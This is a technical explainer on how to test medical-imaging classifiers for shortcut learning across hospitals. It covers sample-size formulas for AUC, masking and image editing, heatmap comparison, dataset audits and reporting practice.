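Re-reading a sample of films helps to decide between these. Testers can mix films from both hospitals, hide where they came from, and have the same radiologists label them all. Suppose the radiologists confirm 80% of the positive labels at the first hospital, 60% at the second, and all the negative labels at both. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to how the films look, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 at both hospitals will appear to score 0.82 at the first and 0.74 at the second. Label errors alone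 would then explain a measured fall of 0.08.

It also helps to choose a label that depends on what the film shows. DeGrave and colleagues suggest predicting a numerical score for the visible evidence of COVID-19, which avoids requiring a classifier to detect an infection that has left no trace on the film.

Testers can then account for differences between the patients in the two datasets by restricting both to the same X-ray view, comparing scores within age bands, and having the radiologists grade severity while they re-read the sample. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the features of a test set with those of the target population, and checking subsets for unexpected associations. For example, the mix of diagnoses may reasonably vary with age, but the choice of slide scanner should not.

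In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), adding CheXpert X-rays to the training data considerably lowered a network's internal performance on four of nine diseases. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that CheXpert has software-generated labels and much older patients.

Testers should match the patients and the disease across hospitals as closely as they can, but let the suspected artefact vary. For example, if they suspect the classifier relies on the grainy look of bedside films, keeping only bedside films from both hospitals would remove the difference the test depends on.

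### Settling the technical choices in advance

The same software should resize the films from both hospitals and scale their brightness. Plotting the pixel values from each source and looking at a few dozen prepared films will catch gross errors such as inverted colours.

Testers should write down the main score, the thresholds and the subgroups before running the classifier. Sensitivity and specificity are worth reporting twice, first with the thresholds from the training hospital and then with thresholds reset on a small local sample that is not part of the test. The difference shows how much of any drop in performance comes from the thresholds alone.

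Testers should choose between versions of the classifier using internal data, then train the chosen design several times from different random starting points to see how much its external score varies.

### How many cases the test needs

The precision of an AUC depends mainly on the smaller of the two groups, which is usually the ill patients. A formula by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil gives its standard error for $n_1$ ill and $n_0$ healthy patients:

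$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}$$

$A$ is the AUC. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random ill patients both score above one random healthy patient, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random ill patient scores above two random healthy ones. Testers rarely know these before the test, but a common approximation is

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}\qquad\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

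For an AUC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The Indiana test of Zech and colleagues had 39 films with pneumonia and 3,768 without, so

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16+38\times0.0267+3767\times0.0711}{39\times3768}}=0.043$$

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ±0.08. With the same 3,768 healthy films, other numbers of ill patients give:

| Films with the disease | Standard error | 95% interval |
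|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.043 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 0.027 | ±0.05 |
| 400 | 0.014 | ±0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | ±0.02 |

Collecting more healthy films in Indiana would hardly have reduced the margin of error. With only 39 cases of pneumonia, it would still be ±0.08 even if the number of healthy films were unlimited.

The generalisation gap is less certain than either the internal or the external score, because their squared standard errors add. If the internal AUC is 0.80, give or take 0.01, testers need about 280 ill patients in the external test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.75. At Indiana's prevalence of 1%, that means about 27,000 films.

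AUC estimates are much less precise for subgroups because they contain fewer cases. The American screening test of Tsue and colleagues contained 102 cancers, which gives an interval of about ±0.05 at an AUC of 0.80, but only 14 of them came from the older scanner, which widens the interval to about ±0.14. Leaving films out also widens the interval. In the invented pneumothorax dataset, it is ±0.03 for all the films, ±0.06 for the version with no link and ±0.08 for the reversed one.

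### What to report, and from how many hospitals

*An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* is a good example of a full report. Its network uses a chest CT scan to predict whether the heart pumps out less than half of its blood with each beat. The external test covered 8,110 scans, 1,415 of them from patients with an abnormal result, and the AUC was 0.762. The paper also gives results by sex, age and race, and a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the output $p$ and the label $y$:

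$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The external Brier score was 0.117, which needs a comparison because the score depends on prevalence. A program that gave every patient the average risk of 17.4% would score $0.174\times0.826$, or 0.144, so the network improved on that by about a fifth. Since the Brier score combines ranking with calibration, a calibration slope is worth adding too.

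The published 95% interval for the AUC, 0.753 to 0.771, looks too narrow. Its half-width is ±0.009, but the Hanley-McNeil formula gives about ±0.015 for that many patients. The published interval probably reflects variation between training runs and omits the uncertainty from sampling the test patients. Authors should state which kind of uncertainty their intervals cover.

If a classifier scores lower at a single external hospital, something other than the artefact could always be the cause. Several hospitals allow a stronger test if the artefact's link with the disease varies among them. The classifier in the four-hospital example uses both a technician's marker and a shadow on the lung. Its AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.65 as the share of ill patients with a marker falls from 90% to 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% and the share of healthy patients with one rises from 10% to 50% in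 equal steps. Harder cases or noisier labels could produce the same decline only if they happened to become more common as the marker's link with the disease weakened.

### Recognising the source

None of this will detect reliance on a clue that works equally well at every hospital tested. To find such a clue, researchers have to examine the classifier, the images or the training data directly.

The simplest check is a source classifier, a network trained to identify which hospital or scanner an image came from. If a capable network can't do this, a diagnostic network of similar ability is unlikely to use the source as a shortcut. For chest X-rays, source classifiers are usually almost perfect, which doesn't settle whether a diagnostic network relies on the source. The next step is to work out how well the hospital alone would predict the disease, as in the pneumonia study.

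Some researchers instead look for traces of an attribute in the diagnostic network's own features. This can mislead, as Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) show in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 CheXpert films, chosen so that 99.5% showed either an ill woman or a healthy man. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the network's features with an AUC of 0.924, and from those of a network trained on balanced data with an AUC of 0.909. The method therefore barely separated the two networks, although the biased one was right for only about 26% of patients in its worst group and the balanced one did substantially better.

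*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses multitask learning, in which a network learns more than one prediction at once, to test for shortcut learning. According to Achara and colleagues' summary of the results, models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. Brown and colleagues caution that these attributes may be causally linked with the disease, in which case some use of them is legitimate.

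### Hiding part of the image

Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs with a black box to test COVID-19 detectors. *Mask of Truth* applied a similar check to 93,203 PadChest films, using software-drawn lung outlines. A network trained on whole films had an AUC of 0.86 for pleural effusion when the lungs were hidden, and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. Networks trained on films with a rectangle over the lungs reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia.

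A radiology resident looked at 75 images of the same kinds. In those with the lungs removed, he found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, and one of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The networks were therefore probably using clues that doctors don't use, though a comparison with one resident on so few images is weak evidence.

Fluid collects around the lungs, so a mask that follows their edge may leave some of it visible. The mask's outline can also reveal disease, which is why the study tried rectangles as well. The AUC was 0.47 when only the lungs were visible and 0.91 when a whole rectangle containing them was visible. Some of that difference may come from real signs of disease at the edge of the lungs, and some from the odd appearance of a film that shows only the lungs.

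A reassuring result from masking can be misleading, as the glaucoma part of the study suggests. Glaucoma shows in the optic disc, at the back of the eye. Networks trained and tested on images without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, while one that saw only the disc reached 0.78, as expected if it was using the right region. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma.

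Masking results are most convincing when an external test supports them. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* covered the eardrum, where a doctor would look for an infection, in photographs of ears. On the datasets from Chile and Ohio, networks trained on the covered images had internal AUCs above 0.90 but did poorly on external data. On a Turkish dataset, one network's internal AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.62 and then to 0.53 as the cover grew to its full size. The Turkish photographs evidently had fewer clues outside the eardrum.

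### Editing the image

Masking removes a whole region, whereas editing changes only one suspected feature. The marker swaps on COVID-19 films were an early example of editing. Newer methods use diffusion models, image generators that can realistically repaint part of a picture. *Mask of Truth* describes two such methods. One, by Weng and colleagues, automatically generates a mask of the area to change. The other, RadEdit, takes a written instruction and two masks, one for the area to change and one for the area to preserve.

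Editing has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on how common the artefact is. In the four-hospital example, erasing a marker lowers the classifier's log-odds of disease by 4.40 (twice the marker's weight of 2.20) at every hospital, including hospital 4, where the external test showed no problem.

Testers have to name the artefact first, and they can't be sure that the generator changes nothing else. A generator trained on few pneumothoraces without drains might partly re-inflate the lung when it removes the drain, and the classifier's output would then rightly fall because the pneumothorax is smaller. Radiologists should check a sample of the edited films, and testers should compare the effect of each edit on the output with the effect of harmless edits of the same size.

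### Comparing heatmaps across networks

Looking at heatmaps one by one is a poor way to find shortcuts, especially those people can't see. Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, compares whole sets of heatmaps. It needs three networks: the one under test, one trained to predict the suspected attribute (sex, in their X-ray experiment), and a baseline trained to diagnose the disease on data balanced for that attribute. For each network, OSCAR divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in every image, and takes each region's median rank.

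If the tested network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex network's. The two might also agree because both pay attention to the middle of the chest, so OSCAR uses the baseline to remove agreement of that sort. With $r$ for the correlation between two rankings, and $T$, $S$ and $B$ for the tested, sex and baseline networks, the partial correlation is

$$r_{TS\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

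For example, if $r_{TS}$ is 0.8, $r_{TB}$ is 0.6 and $r_{SB}$ is 0.5, the result is 0.72, so most of the resemblance remains after allowing for the baseline.

On the skewed CheXpert data, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell as the researchers added X-rays that broke the pattern, as a measure of reliance should. On brain scans, where the training data linked Alzheimer's disease to sex, it was 0.89.

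The method requires data in which the attribute is recorded, and enough of it to train a balanced baseline. The images must also line up, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each. The p-values come from shuffling the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring parts of a heatmap resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too small. Like any heatmap, the result shows which regions a network uses but not why.

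Another approach measures how many layers a network needs to reach its prediction. Boland and colleagues, as described by Dombrowski and colleagues, reasoned that a network using an easy shortcut should need fewer layers. They compared networks trained with and without artificial shortcuts, such as small red squares, on the same test images. This check has been tried only on artificial shortcuts, and it needs a reference dataset without the shortcut, which a hospital seldom has.

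### Auditing the training data

Researchers can also look for likely shortcuts before training a diagnostic network. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit, G-AUDIT, that measures two things about each recorded attribute. Three of the eight researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The first measure is utility, or how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information, meaning the drop in uncertainty (entropy, $H$) about the label $Y$ once the attribute $A$ is known:

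$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

At hospital 1 in the four-hospital example, half the patients are ill, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing whether the film has a marker reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the marker's utility is 0.53 bits. The shadow's is only 0.28. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories, so its figures are on a different scale.)

The second measure is detectability, or how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. A network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease, so where the disease causes the image, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks on ill and healthy patients. They audited the ISIC 2019 skin photographs, with malignancy as the label:

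| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes are unrelated to the patient. One example is original image size, which is probably a proxy for the camera or clinic. Networks could infer it even though every image had been cropped and resized to the same dimensions.

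To find out how much a utility of 0.05 might reduce performance, the researchers stamped an easily visible mark on the images, varied how often it matched the diagnosis, and tested the trained networks with the link reversed. When the mark's utility was similar to that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their links to the diagnosis seldom reverse completely. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably detected nearly imperceptible planted artefacts in a check involving hundreds of trained models.

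The audit covers only recorded attributes, and it excluded images with missing entries. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease. If the records for hospital 1 listed the shadow as well as the marker, G-AUDIT could flag both as useful and detectable, and a doctor would have to decide which of them belongs in a diagnosis. The audit measures the risk of shortcuts in the data, so testers still have to check whether a given classifier relies on them.

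### Estimating the external score without external data

Ong Ly and colleagues tried to predict how well a classifier would do elsewhere from the training hospital's data alone. They shuffled the pixels of every image at random. This destroys all anatomy and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark, which depends on things like the scanner's settings. If a network trained on shuffled images can still predict the disease, they reason, the dataset contains clues that won't carry over, and they deduct those from the internal AUC:

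$$\text{estimate}=\text{internal AUC}-\text{shuffled AUC}+0.5$$

Here are four of their eleven comparisons:

| Trained on | Tested on | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| PTB-XL heart tracings | LUDB heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

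The abstract gives the accuracy of the estimates as "to within 4% on average", but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this average. The absolute error of the estimates was about 0.05 on average and 0.18 in the worst case. The internal scores were off by about 0.17 on average, so adding the estimates is an improvement on reporting internal scores alone. For the networks trained only on CheXpert, however, the internal score was closer to the truth than the estimate.

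The paper does not compare its method with a constant guess. Guessing an external AUC of 0.70 every time would have given an average error of about 0.06, only slightly larger than the method's. Nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.70, and the method's estimates do tend to be higher where the external scores are higher. But eleven comparisons, several of which share a dataset, are too few to show that the formula works in general.

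The reasoning behind it also has gaps. Disease can change the mix of light and dark, as when fluid whitens a lung. Networks trained on shuffled images averaged only 0.52 on shuffled external ones, which Ong Ly and colleagues take as evidence that nearly all the clues were specific to the training dataset. But a genuine sign of disease would also fail to carry over if the second hospital's scanner used a different brightness scale. And a network that relies on brightness when images are shuffled may ignore it when the anatomy is visible, so the deduction can be too large.

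It can also be too small, because shuffling hides clues that depend on shape or position. For example, swapping a left marker for a right one may barely change the mix of light and dark. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest other transformations, such as masking the lungs.

### What developers, hospitals and regulators do

External testing is still rare in some fields. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that 2 of 61 studies tested their model on data from another institution or region. In *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET in early Alzheimer’s disease*, 2 of 9 studies had an independent test set. Both reviews cover narrow fields, but even in the much larger review by Kelly and colleagues, fewer than a third of radiology studies had any external validation.

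A team led by Shannon Walston of Osaka Metropolitan University found 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products already on sale, the Dutch news site ICT&health reports. The most studied product, a chest X-ray reader called Lunit Insight CXR, had 34 studies, while 135 products had one each. Only 77 of the 545 studies (14%) included both the number of patients in demographic groups and the product's performance in those groups.

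Walston's team also checked whether studies of tuberculosis detectors had enough patients to compare men with women, and 67% of the datasets were at risk of having too few. For example, if a detector finds 27 of 30 women with tuberculosis, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 97% by the Wilson method, which the team used.

Because performance varies so much between hospitals, there is a good case for each hospital to test a classifier on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the test as machines and patients change. *Mask of Truth* recommends testing and further training a model on the target population before it moves to a new hospital. A local test shows whether the classifier works there now, which matters most to the hospital. The test still has to include patients for whom a shortcut shared between hospitals would fail, such as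 those with an untreated pneumothorax.

The number of labelled films a test needs depends mostly on prevalence. To measure an AUC of 0.80 to within ±0.05, a hospital needs about 380 labelled films if 34% of its films show pneumonia, but about 11,000 if only 1% do. At one minute per film, labelling 11,000 takes a radiologist over 180 hours for every round of testing. The low-prevalence hospital could save work by searching its reports for likely cases and re-reading those films along with a sample of the rest, but it would miss the cases that the original radiologist missed. Walston's team suggests sharing the work through joint infrastructure, such as public-private partnerships or external quality laboratories.

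Reporting guidelines cover much of what readers need. According to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), the TRIPOD+AI guideline says that prediction studies should report their evaluation data, discrimination, calibration, thresholds and uncertainty. A study could report all of these without examining shortcuts, because they describe how well a model predicts, not what evidence it uses.

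The FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator have jointly published guiding principles for machine learning. The fourth, as Ong Ly and colleagues summarise it, is that training and test sets should not overlap and that developers should consider factors related to data acquisition and site. A random split of one hospital's patients meets only the first of these conditions. Ong Ly and colleagues propose their shuffling method as a way for regulators to measure the effect of those factors. The method had an error of 0.18 on one of the eleven comparisons, so it would be a poor substitute for asking developers for results from a second hospital.
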